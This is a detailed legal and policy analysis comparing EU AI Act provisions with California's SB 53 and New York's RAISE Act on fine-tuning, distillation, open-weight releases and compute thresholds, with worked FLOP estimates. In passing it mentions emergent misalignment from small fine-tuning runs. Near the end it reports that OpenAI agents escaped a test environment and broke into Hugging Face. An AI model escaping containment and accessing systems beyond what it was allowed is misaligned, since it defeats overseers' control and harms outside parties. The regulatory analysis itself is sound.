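The fixed thresholds still apply as fallbacks when a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. This is usually lower than the threshold based on the model's actual compute. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP allows 1.7 × 10^24 of modification, but the fallback allows only 3.3 × 10^22, a fiftieth as much. Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate the original compute, and they often can if the developer has published the model's parameter and token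 counts. The fallback is higher only in unusual cases, such as when the Commission has designated a model well below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk.

Many labs let customers fine-tune a model through an API, which can make it unclear who is modifying it. The customer supplies the data, while the lab runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission decides these cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would often make the lab the modifier of its own model. According to CADE, the AI Office's newer FAQ also refers to operational control over the result.

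The guidelines do not explain how to add up modifications by different companies. If one company adds 30 percent to a model's compute and a second adds 30 percent to the result, the final model has about 1.7 times the original compute, yet neither company has crossed its threshold.

### What a modifier owes once it is a provider

If the base is an ordinary general-purpose model and the modified model's training compute stays below 10^25 FLOP, the duties are light. The company must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. It also needs an authorised representative if it is based outside the EU. The usual exemptions for openly licensed models can reduce these duties further. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025), by the compliance professionals Endal, Vcric and colleagues, calls the obligations manageable,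 partly because companies usually need the same records for other purposes.

If the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the upper-tier duties, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks. In the April draft, the Commission expected the modifier to reassess the risks of the whole model, using any information it had about the original. The final guidelines do not repeat this, but the risks of a modification seem hard to assess separately from the model.

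Timing is another problem. The provider of a model released before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, and Endal and colleagues consider it unclear what this means for a company that substantially modifies that model in the meantime. The Commission treats later development as part of the same model only when the original provider does it or has someone else do it. A version modified independently by another company would therefore seem to be a new model with no extra time to comply, even though that company may still be waiting for documentation of the base model.

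### Bases below 10^25 FLOP

A base model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can end up above that threshold after another company modifies it. The April draft explicitly made the modifier the provider of a model with systemic risk if the compute used for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or should have known, the original figure. Without this rule, nobody would have assessed the combined model's systemic risks, because the original provider had no duty to do so. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg support the rule, arguing that it stops companies from avoiding the upper tier by dividing development among several firms.

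The section on modifiers in the July guidelines no longer contains the rule, but most of its effect remains. A company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original model's compute becomes the provider of a new model, and the European Commission counts the compute behind any existing weights toward the new model's total. Suppose a company adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP to a base of 6 × 10^24. The company is a provider because its modification used 83 percent of the original compute. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk applies. The company then has all the upper-tier duties, beginning with notifying the Commission, unless it successfully contests the presumption.

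The change matters for bases just below the threshold. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a base of 9 × 10^24, the total is again 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification is only 22 percent of the original. Under the April draft, the modifier would have had full upper-tier duties. Under the final guidelines, it is probably not a provider at all, and the original provider's model is still at 9 × 10^24, so apparently nobody has to notify the Commission. This gap is narrow, because it affects only bases above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP:

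7.5 × 10^24 + (7.5 × 10^24 ÷ 3) = 10^25 FLOP

For any smaller base, a modification that takes the total past 10^25 is also more than a third of the original compute.

### Small changes with large effects

Most fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original compute, and companies can change a model's behaviour in some ways without any training. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The Swiss company Unique AI uses this technique and chains of prompts to build tools for banks. It does not alter the underlying models, and Endal and colleagues report that it leaves the model provider's duties to the companies that supply those models.

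Hacker and Holweg object that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risks. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes unexpectedly, well beyond the subject of the new data. They also describe an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If the organisation does not count as a provider, nobody has to evaluate the resulting chatbot, because the original provider did not make the change and may not know of it.

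Their alternative keeps the one-third compute threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a structured search for harm that the modification might cause. If the scan finds major risks, the modifier becomes a provider regardless of compute. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on heavily biased data would not. This would track risk better than compute alone, but each company would be judging its own modification and would have an obvious interest in finding nothing serious.

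The Commission already has some room to act in such cases, because one-third is only an indicative criterion and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. However, it tells companies in its general FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed a third. A company that relied on that sentence would have good reason to complain if the Commission later applied a stricter standard.

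It is also uncertain who is responsible for a model after a smaller modification. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick infers that the original provider probably is, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg would go further and treat a company as the provider if it merely puts its corporate name on someone else's model. That seems doubtful, because a provider under the Act must also have developed the model or had it developed.

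### The American clause and its two readings

California and New York have no one-third rule. Both use the same clause to count fine-tuning toward their 10^26 threshold. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the compute total includes the original training run plus any further training or other material changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

That is easy to apply when one company does all the training. When a second company does the fine-tuning, there are two possible readings:

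- **Combined compute.** The base developer's compute counts toward the fine-tuned model. The clause refers to "the original training run" without requiring the same company to have done it, and a "preceding foundation model" could be anyone's.
- **Own compute.** Only the fine-tuner's compute counts. "The developer" suggests one company that did both the original run and the later work, and a fine-tuner did not do the original run.

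The laws place duties on frontier developers, and a frontier developer must have trained a model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. Under the combined reading, a student who fine-tuned a 5 × 10^26 model on a laptop would have made a frontier model, but would probably not be a frontier developer, because the student used almost none of those operations. The definition arguably refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run, but it would be a strain to say that the student "used" computing that another company paid for years earlier.

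| Hypothetical fine-tuner | Frontier model on combined compute? | Frontier model on own compute? | Is the fine-tuner a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up adds 5 × 10^24 to a base of 5 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No |
| Company adds 6 × 10^25 to a base of 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Company adds 1.2 × 10^26 to a base of 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab with its own 2 × 10^26 model adds 5 × 10^24 to a rival's base of 5 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes, because of its own model |

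The two readings differ in practice only in the last row. The lab is already a frontier developer, so if its version of the rival's model is a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on release and report critical safety incidents involving that model. If only its own compute counts, it probably has to do neither. The transparency report requirement also covers "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and the statute doesn't say whose model that must be, which slightly favours requiring the report.

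On balance, the combined reading seems to fit the text better. The definition of a frontier model depends on how much compute went into the model, and the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much of that compute the person used. If the first definition already excluded other people's compute, the second would add much less. The words "the developer applies" still have a purpose, because they prevent customers' fine-tuning from pushing the original developer's model over the compute threshold.

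The main practical argument for the own-compute reading is that a fine-tuner has records of its own compute but may not know how much was used to train the base model. California's Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review how easily developers can tell in advance whether SB 53 covers them.

Published legal commentary does not settle the question. In Davis Wright Tremaine's view, merely using or building on another developer's model does not make a company a frontier developer. That is consistent with the emphasis on the person's own compute, but it concerns companies that do no training. Cooley points out that post-training can take a model across the threshold, which is compatible with both readings.

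In the third row of the table, the American laws are broader than the EU's, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to modify a model trained with 5 × 10^26 is a frontier developer in both states, but it has added only 24 percent to the model's original training compute, so it does not meet the Commission's criterion for becoming a provider.

SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have avoided the ambiguity. It had a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, which applied to the fine-tuning alone. A model fine-tuned below that threshold would have been a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for it. A company that used 5 × 10^25 operations, costing perhaps $56 million, to modify a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would have crossed the threshold. That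 company would not be a frontier developer under today's state laws or meet the EU criterion.

### Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further, with a large amount of reinforcement learning. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's training.

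That is enough for a rough estimate. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. Moonshot trained it on about 30.5 trillion tokens in all, of which 15.5 trillion came from its predecessor, Kimi K2:

Base: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.5 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Cursor's training: 3 × 5.9 × 10^24 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Total: ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The true figures could differ noticeably. The formula leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, "about a quarter" is a round number, and Cursor may have counted its compute differently from how the Commission would.

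Cursor's training used about three times the original model's compute, or nine times the one-third threshold in the EU guidelines. For base models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which might exclude the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Even if only a ninth of Cursor's compute counted, it would roughly reach the threshold. Cursor is therefore very likely the provider of Composer 2, assuming it sells the model in the EU.

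The total training compute is also more than twice the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the base model's was below it. On this estimate, Cursor's share alone would exceed the threshold. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to meet even the one-third criterion.

Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is not general-purpose because it is a coding model, but it might do better to accept that the model is general-purpose and argue that it does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission's April draft gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might be too narrow, but the final guidelines omit this example and treat code as a form of text. Hacker and Holweg argue that coding is not a narrow task, since software runs in finance, medicine, defence and almost every other sector. Composer 2 also began as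 a general model and presumably kept many of its non-coding abilities.

Neither state law covers Composer 2 under either reading, because its combined compute is less than a quarter of the 10^26-operation threshold. Even counting Moonshot's compute, Cursor would have needed more than five times as much training on the same base to produce a frontier model. Cursor would be a frontier developer only if it had trained, or begun to train, another model above the threshold.

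### Distillation from another company's model

Fine-tuning a model requires its weights, or at least the original developer's help, but distilling one requires only its outputs. A company can pay for ordinary access, collect millions of answers and train a student model on them.

Suppose a company trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It bought 1 trillion of these tokens, which are private text generated by another lab's model. That model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 1 trillion parameters per token.

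Training the student: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Generating the text: 2 × (1 × 10^12) × (1 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The Commission counts both amounts but excludes the parent's training, so the total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk does not apply to the student. The company would have to guess the second figure, because labs rarely disclose the size of their commercial models. The one-third rule does not fit this case well, since the company has not modified the parent. Hacker and Holweg would presume that a student distilled from a model above a compute threshold has inherited its parent's capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under the current guidelines, the Commission would instead have to designate the student as a model with systemic risk.

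The student model's training compute is far below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California and New York. A lawyer might argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the parent foundation model, so the parent's compute counts too, but a company that trains a new model on another model's answers has not modified that other model. New York's legislative history also weakens the argument. The legislature first gave distillation its own clause, which suggests that it did not expect the general wording to cover distillation, and then removed the clause.

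The dropped clause would have made the student model in this example a frontier model, because its training run would cost about $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour, above the $5 million minimum. The company would still have had no duties until it passed the old law's $100 million spending total, which would require training about fifteen models of this size. The clause would mainly have affected large labs and unusually well-funded distillers.

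Companies can also combine the two techniques by fine-tuning an open-weight base model on a stronger model's answers. The EU's one-third test then compares the compute used for fine-tuning with the compute used to train the base model, and doesn't take the stronger model into account. If the base model has 70 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, fine-tuning it on 500 billion tokens of such answers takes about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4 percent of the original compute. The company would be well below the one-third threshold however much the model improved.

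## Open-weight releases

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, and the developer cannot then see how people use the copies or take them back. The EU AI Act exempts some open models from some documentation requirements, but only if they are not classified as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply the same rules to open and closed models.

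### What the EU exemption removes

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act exempt a provider from three duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes certain information about it. The European Commission lists which duties are waived and which still apply.

| Duty | Qualifying open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | No | Yes |
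| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | No | Yes |

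The European Commission cites recital 102 to explain why open models are exempt from the documentation duties. Open models can help research and the EU economy, and a developer that publishes its model's weights and architecture has already provided much of the transparency those duties are meant to ensure. The two copyright-related duties still apply because published weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

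### The conditions

Many open-weight models do not qualify, because the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the exemption is lost. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on passing on the model or its components
- a requirement to get a further licence above a certain number of users
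- a requirement to buy a commercial licence for particular uses

Developers may require users to credit them or to share modified versions on the same terms. The Commission calls these the only acceptable restrictions on use, but a few paragraphs later it also accepts safety terms if they are proportionate and objective and do not unfairly target particular groups. A ban on using the model to design weapons would presumably qualify, but a clause letting the developer forbid any use it considered harmful would be harder to defend.

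The developer also cannot charge for the model, directly or indirectly. It can publish the weights and sell optional extras, such as technical support or a premium version with more features. It loses the exemption if people can use the model only through its website and the site charges them or shows them ads. Collecting personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data only for security and makes no commercial gain from it. A developer could therefore lose the exemption by adding email addresses from a download form to a marketing list.

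Finally, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and enough information for others to use the model. That information includes the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. The developer can keep its training code and datasets secret, as long as it publishes the summary of training content.

### Licences that restrict commercial use or EU users

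If an American lab trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and published the weights for research use only, while selling licences to businesses, it would not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The research licence restricts use, and the Commission also treats this kind of dual licensing as charging for the model. The lab would therefore have all the ordinary duties of a provider, including appointing a representative in the EU. A licence that was free for everyone except companies with more than 100 million users would not qualify either, even though the restriction would affect very few companies.

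Suppose the lab allows commercial use but bars people and companies in the EU. This licence almost certainly fails too. The Commission treats access as a right of "anyone interested", and gives country of origin as an example of an unfair reason to refuse it. The lab could hardly call the restriction a safety term, because it targets a group of users rather than a dangerous use.

The lab has no duties in the EU if the model stays out of it, so losing the exemption matters only if the model reaches the EU market anyway, for instance because the lab sells Europeans access to a version it hosts itself. The lab would then have the full set of ordinary duties.

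### No exemption in California or New York

SB 53 contains no exception for open models, and the exceptions in the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act cover only academic research and the Empire AI consortium. Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, because anyone can then use, modify and copy the model. A frontier developer must therefore publish its transparency report by the time it uploads the weights. The report must include any general restrictions on use, which for an open model would mean the main terms of the licence.

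Take two general-purpose models, both published worldwide under a fully permissive licence:

| | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Upper tier, with no exemption | Upper tier, with no exemption |
| California and New York, revenue of $500 million or less | No report on release and no incident reports | Basic transparency report and incident reports |
| California and New York, revenue above $500 million | No report on release and no incident reports | Also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

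Under the EU AI Act, the developer of the smaller model must notify the European Commission before the large pre-training run and evaluate the model for systemic risks, but it can publish the weights in California without reporting anything to the state.

If the larger model's developer has revenue above $500 million, it must consider what other people might do with the weights, because "catastrophic risk" includes risk from deployment. Both laws exclude risk from information that is already public, but in AGORA's copy of SB 53 the exclusion applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". Under that wording, a developer cannot dismiss a risk just because a rival's open model already provides the same information.

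SB 53 mentions open source only where it requires California's Department of Technology to consider input from "the open-source community" in its yearly review of the law's definitions.

### Recent American releases

Reflection AI, which is based in New York according to Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, gives enough detail for an estimate of its training compute. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them at a time, and Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens:

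6 × (23 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That figure is a third of the EU threshold, but it excludes a very large reinforcement learning run. Pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, and reinforcement learning took four weeks on 10,500 chips of the same type, or about 1.7 times as much chip time. If the chips were equally efficient in both stages, reinforcement learning added 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 8.9 × 10^24. If pre-training took only 23 days, the total is just above the EU threshold of 10^25.

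The true figure is probably lower, because chips usually do fewer operations per second when a model is generating text than when it is pre-training. Reflection also reported more than 100 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Generating a token and then learning from it takes about eight operations per active parameter, so 100 million attempts would need to average about 365,000 tokens each to take Beam past 10^25. That is possible for long tasks but seems high. Beam is probably below the EU threshold, though only Reflection's records could confirm this. If it is, whether the exemption applies would depend on the licence.

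Beam is far below 10^26 operations by any of these estimates, so it is not a frontier model under either state's law. Reflection's next model could be one. The company signed a $6.3 billion computing deal with SpaceX in summer 2026, and at the hypothetical rental price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than 2 percent of that amount.

*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, the day before Beam. The parameter count alone is not enough to determine which laws cover the model. If Meta trained it on as many tokens as Beam and it used every parameter for each token, training would have taken about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above all three thresholds. With the same number of tokens but only the small share of parameters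 that Beam uses for each one, training would have taken about 5.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below all three.

On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would release its open model Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027, when New York's RAISE Act will be in force.

### Whether powerful open models should be exempt

The main argument against exempting powerful open-weight models is that their release is irreversible. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it hosts can add filters, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, these measures don't affect the copies people already have, and users can often remove a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

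The EU's reason for the exemption also fits powerful models poorly. Publishing the weights provides transparency, but inspecting them doesn't reveal whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, so someone has to test it.

Developers of open models reply that openness has benefits that closed models cannot offer. Constantin quotes Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, as saying, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open". A business with its own copy does not depend on a supplier that might raise prices or withdraw the model, and independent researchers can study a model more closely when they have the weights. These are good reasons to allow open releases, as the EU's upper tier does, but weaker reasons to skip the testing, because most outside research on an open model can begin only after its release.

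A stronger reply is that the duties may do little good when equally capable open models are already available. In Marshall's comparison of the companies' own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the best Chinese models. Requiring an American developer to evaluate a weaker model will not make the stronger Chinese ones harder to download. The developer of a weaker model could contest the presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission would compare the model with the most advanced models overall, not assess how much it adds to the risk from models already in circulation.

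The case for requiring evaluations of powerful open models seems strong, at least for models more capable than anything people can already download. Developers can probably afford the evaluations, since a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million at the same rental price. The EU's documentation duties are harder to justify for these models because the architecture and weights are already public, but the documentation also covers the training process, the data and the energy used.

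### Who is responsible after release

In the EU, a developer that uploads its model to a public repository is the provider, not the company that runs the repository. If many people build a model together, the provider is usually the project's coordinator, though the European Commission decides this case by case. A company that downloads a model and builds it into a product may have duties for the product as an AI system. It takes over duties for the model only if it changes the model substantially, which normally means using more than a third as much compute as the original training did.

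The Commission justifies that line partly by saying that providers cannot foresee the effects of such large modifications, so it presumably expects them to foresee the effects of smaller ones. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning is cheap and common enough that the provider of an upper-tier model should probably test for it before publishing the weights.

The Commission's powers are weaker after an open release. It can ask a provider to recall a model from the market, but the provider can delete only its own copy. Duties to protect the weights from theft still matter while the developer is training and testing the model, but they lose most of their purpose once anyone can download the weights.

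In California and New York, the developer must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, but it may never learn of incidents on other people's computers. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Members of the public can also report incidents in both states, but a downloader who is not a frontier developer is not required to report them.

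One type of incident is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights that leads to death or injury. This hardly fits an open model, because the licence authorises people to copy and change it. If someone fine-tunes the model and the new version causes harm, it is also unclear whether the incident still involves the original developer's model. New York's law expressly leaves a large frontier developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. That argument might help in a lawsuit, but it would not excuse the developer from filing its own reports.

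### Developers that exclude the EU

Suppose a Chinese lab publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP under a licence that clearly forbids distribution and use in the EU. A software company in Texas builds the model into a payroll assistant and sells the assistant in Spain. The Texas company is then the provider of the model under the European Commission's rule on exclusion.

If a model's licence excludes the EU, a company that brings the model there breaches the licence and cannot use the open-source exemption. It must therefore document a model it did not train and summarise training data it has probably never seen. If training the model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would also have the upper-tier duties. It could run the evaluations because it has the weights, but it would struggle to assess risks that depend on how the lab trained the model. A clear exclusion will probably deter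 careful companies from bringing the model into the EU.

The exclusion has to cover products built on the weights as well as downloads. If the lab barred European companies from using the weights but let American companies sell Europeans products built on them, it would remain the provider, because it would not have excluded integration into systems intended for the Union market.

It is less clear whether a licence clause is enough when the files are on a public website. The Commission's rule on exclusion concerns models that a developer first supplies outside the Union, but people in the EU can download openly published weights as soon as anyone else can. The Commission also counts an upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market" as placing a model on the market. Blocking downloads from the EU as well would probably be safer.

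The rule also has a gap. It makes a company the provider only if the company builds the model into a system, and someone who just copies the weights to a European website has neither done that nor developed the model.

### American companies that host Chinese models

Many American companies use Chinese open models because the models cost less, according to Marshall, and often rent access from a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. Suppose an American cloud company hosts an unmodified Chinese model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells access in the United States and Europe.

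If the Chinese lab has made the model available in the EU, the lab is the provider and has all the upper-tier duties, including the duty to appoint a representative. The host has no duties as a model provider. If the lab has clearly excluded the EU, the result may depend on what the host sells. A chatbot is an AI system, so a host that sells one would become the provider of the model inside it. API access alone is probably not an AI system, because the customer adds the interface. If so, the customer who builds the European product would seem to be the provider.

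A host that has never trained or begun to train a frontier model has no duties under the California and New York laws, even if it deploys this model by selling access to it. The Chinese lab is a frontier developer as SB 53 is worded, and also under New York's law if its model operates in the state. If the lab ignored both laws, American customers could use the model without anyone having published a transparency report. The states could easily reach the host, but it would have broken neither law, so they would have to pursue a company in China.

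The position is less certain if the host has trained a frontier model of its own, as a large cloud company might have. A frontier developer must publish a report for "a new frontier model", and neither law specifies that the model must be its own. Read literally, that wording would require the host to publish a report on the Chinese model. The duty is probably better read as covering only the developer's own models, because a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its safety framework, which applies only to its own frontier models. A model that the Chinese lab has already released may also not count as "new".

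## Which American models and companies each law reaches

Outsiders still have no official list of the companies or models these laws cover, so they have to apply the laws' tests to researchers' estimates and a few company statements.

### Models above each line

Epoch AI has the fullest public count, listing 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list stops at about the middle of 2025. American companies made 26 of them: OpenAI made eight, Google six, Anthropic five, Meta, xAI and Inflection two each, and NVIDIA one. The other seven came from China, France and Saudi Arabia. The 33 models came from 12 developers, which is within the range of 5 to 15 that the chairs of the EU's safety and security chapter had assumed.

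The number of models in the EU's upper tier could be higher than 33, because Epoch could not rule out another 22 models that it thinks are probably below the threshold. It could also be lower. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and the AI Act requires more than that. Epoch counts OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately, but OpenAI probably built them on an existing model. The Commission treats everything built on one large pre-training run as a single model. The 33 also include Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

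Only two of the 33 models were above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and classes the estimate as high-precision. It puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but calls that figure speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A later Epoch summary, from September 2026, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Grok-3 and Grok 4 are therefore the only two models that public evidence places firmly above the American threshold, and both come from xAI, which is now SpaceXAI.

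There are probably more. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The projection counts only new training runs. A lab that releases three versions of a model from one run adds one to Epoch's count, but each version above 10^26 could need its own transparency report in California. If the middle projection is roughly right, most of the models above the American threshold have no public compute figure. Anthropic's recent disclosure is a reason to suspect that the true number is closer to the conservative projection.

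### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), in Chinese, gives the most detailed account of the post. A short wire report, 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), gives the same figure and attributes it to the company.

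McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. "Most" suggests that a few, presumably the largest, are above the threshold. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the exceptions are Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5, and that several other Opus models are below it. The disclosure surprised Nesov, who follows these numbers closely and had previously guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series.

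It does fit what Anthropic had told the software developer and blogger Simon Willison in March 2025, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). At the hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, $20 million to $50 million buys roughly 1.8 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes Epoch's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 for the model.

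But Anthropic also told Willison that future models would be much bigger. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If growth continued at that rate from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, a leading model in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier apparently used less than a fiftieth of that. McCandlish's explanation is that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

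Nobody outside the company can confirm the figure. McCandlish used it to argue for regulation that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, and he acknowledged that disclosing it hurt the company competitively, so it is not obviously self-serving, though it also makes the company look efficient. The figure is probably accurate by Anthropic's own method of counting, but that method may differ from those in the laws.

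backslashN reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training, but two gaps remain. The first is that the figure may leave out the training behind earlier versions, which the state laws also count. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes the figure as the compute for a single training run. A model could therefore exceed the threshold in total even though each run was far below it.

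The second gap is synthetic data. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training text, but McCandlish did not say whether his figure includes it. If a model with a trillion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens for a smaller one, that adds 10^25 FLOP, enough to reach the EU threshold even without the smaller model's own training.

### What follows under each law

Anthropic remains a frontier developer in California, and will be one in New York, if it has trained or begun to train at least one general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. McCandlish's wording implies that it has. Its revenue is far above $500 million, so it is also a large frontier developer.

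But neither state requires transparency reports or incident reports for models below the threshold. Anthropic in 2026 may fit the earlier hypothetical of a company with one flagship model above the threshold and more widely used models below it.

Anthropic may still publish long safety reports on these models, as developers often do for new models whether or not a law requires it. But if the company did not publish one for a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, California could not use SB 53 to demand it.

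In the EU, an Anthropic model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is in the upper tier, so Anthropic must evaluate it and report serious incidents. Some of the models McCandlish described as using "considerably less" than 10^26 must fall in this range, since IT之家 reports that he expects a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has recommended since June, to cover more Claude models. Others could be smaller models at, say, 5 × 10^24, which would be in the upper tier only if the Commission designated them.

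None of this applies easily to other companies. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see their training data. If he is right, a competitor would need more compute to reach the same capability. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations might then be as capable as another lab's model trained with 2 × 10^26, but only the other lab would have to file a report. The more efficient developer would have fewer duties under the state laws, even though the two models posed the same risk.

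IT之家 also reports McCandlish as saying that reliance on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident unregulated. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the model behind the agents took less than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the incident. McCandlish's basis for his claim is unclear, because he cannot see OpenAI's figures. California's lawsuit over the attack relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which is consistent with his claim but does not confirm it.

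His statement also covers only released models. On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. According to 机器之心, the charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic has not released, and the November model is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The charts show performance, and the coverage includes no compute totals for the three models. If any of them took more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic's framework must cover internal use of that model under California's law now and under New York's from January. Otherwise, the states' rules on internal use would not cover some of the company's most capable models.

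### Company by company

The compute figures in this table are Epoch AI's estimates unless otherwise noted. In the EU column, each company is assumed to offer its models on the EU market.

| Company | Best public compute figure | EU upper tier | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10^25 (low-precision estimate). Nothing for GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | Very probably a large frontier developer; unclear which models are frontier models |
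| Anthropic | Most 2026 models below 10^26 (company statement). Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative estimate) | Yes | Large frontier developer; most of its 2026 models apparently not frontier models |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5.0 × 10^25 (low-precision estimate). Gemini 2.5 Pro: above 10^25, no figure | Yes | Very probably a large frontier developer; unclear which models are frontier models |
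| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary estimate). Llama 3.1-405B: 3.8 × 10^25 (high-precision estimate) | Yes | Probably a large frontier developer, because of newer models without figures |
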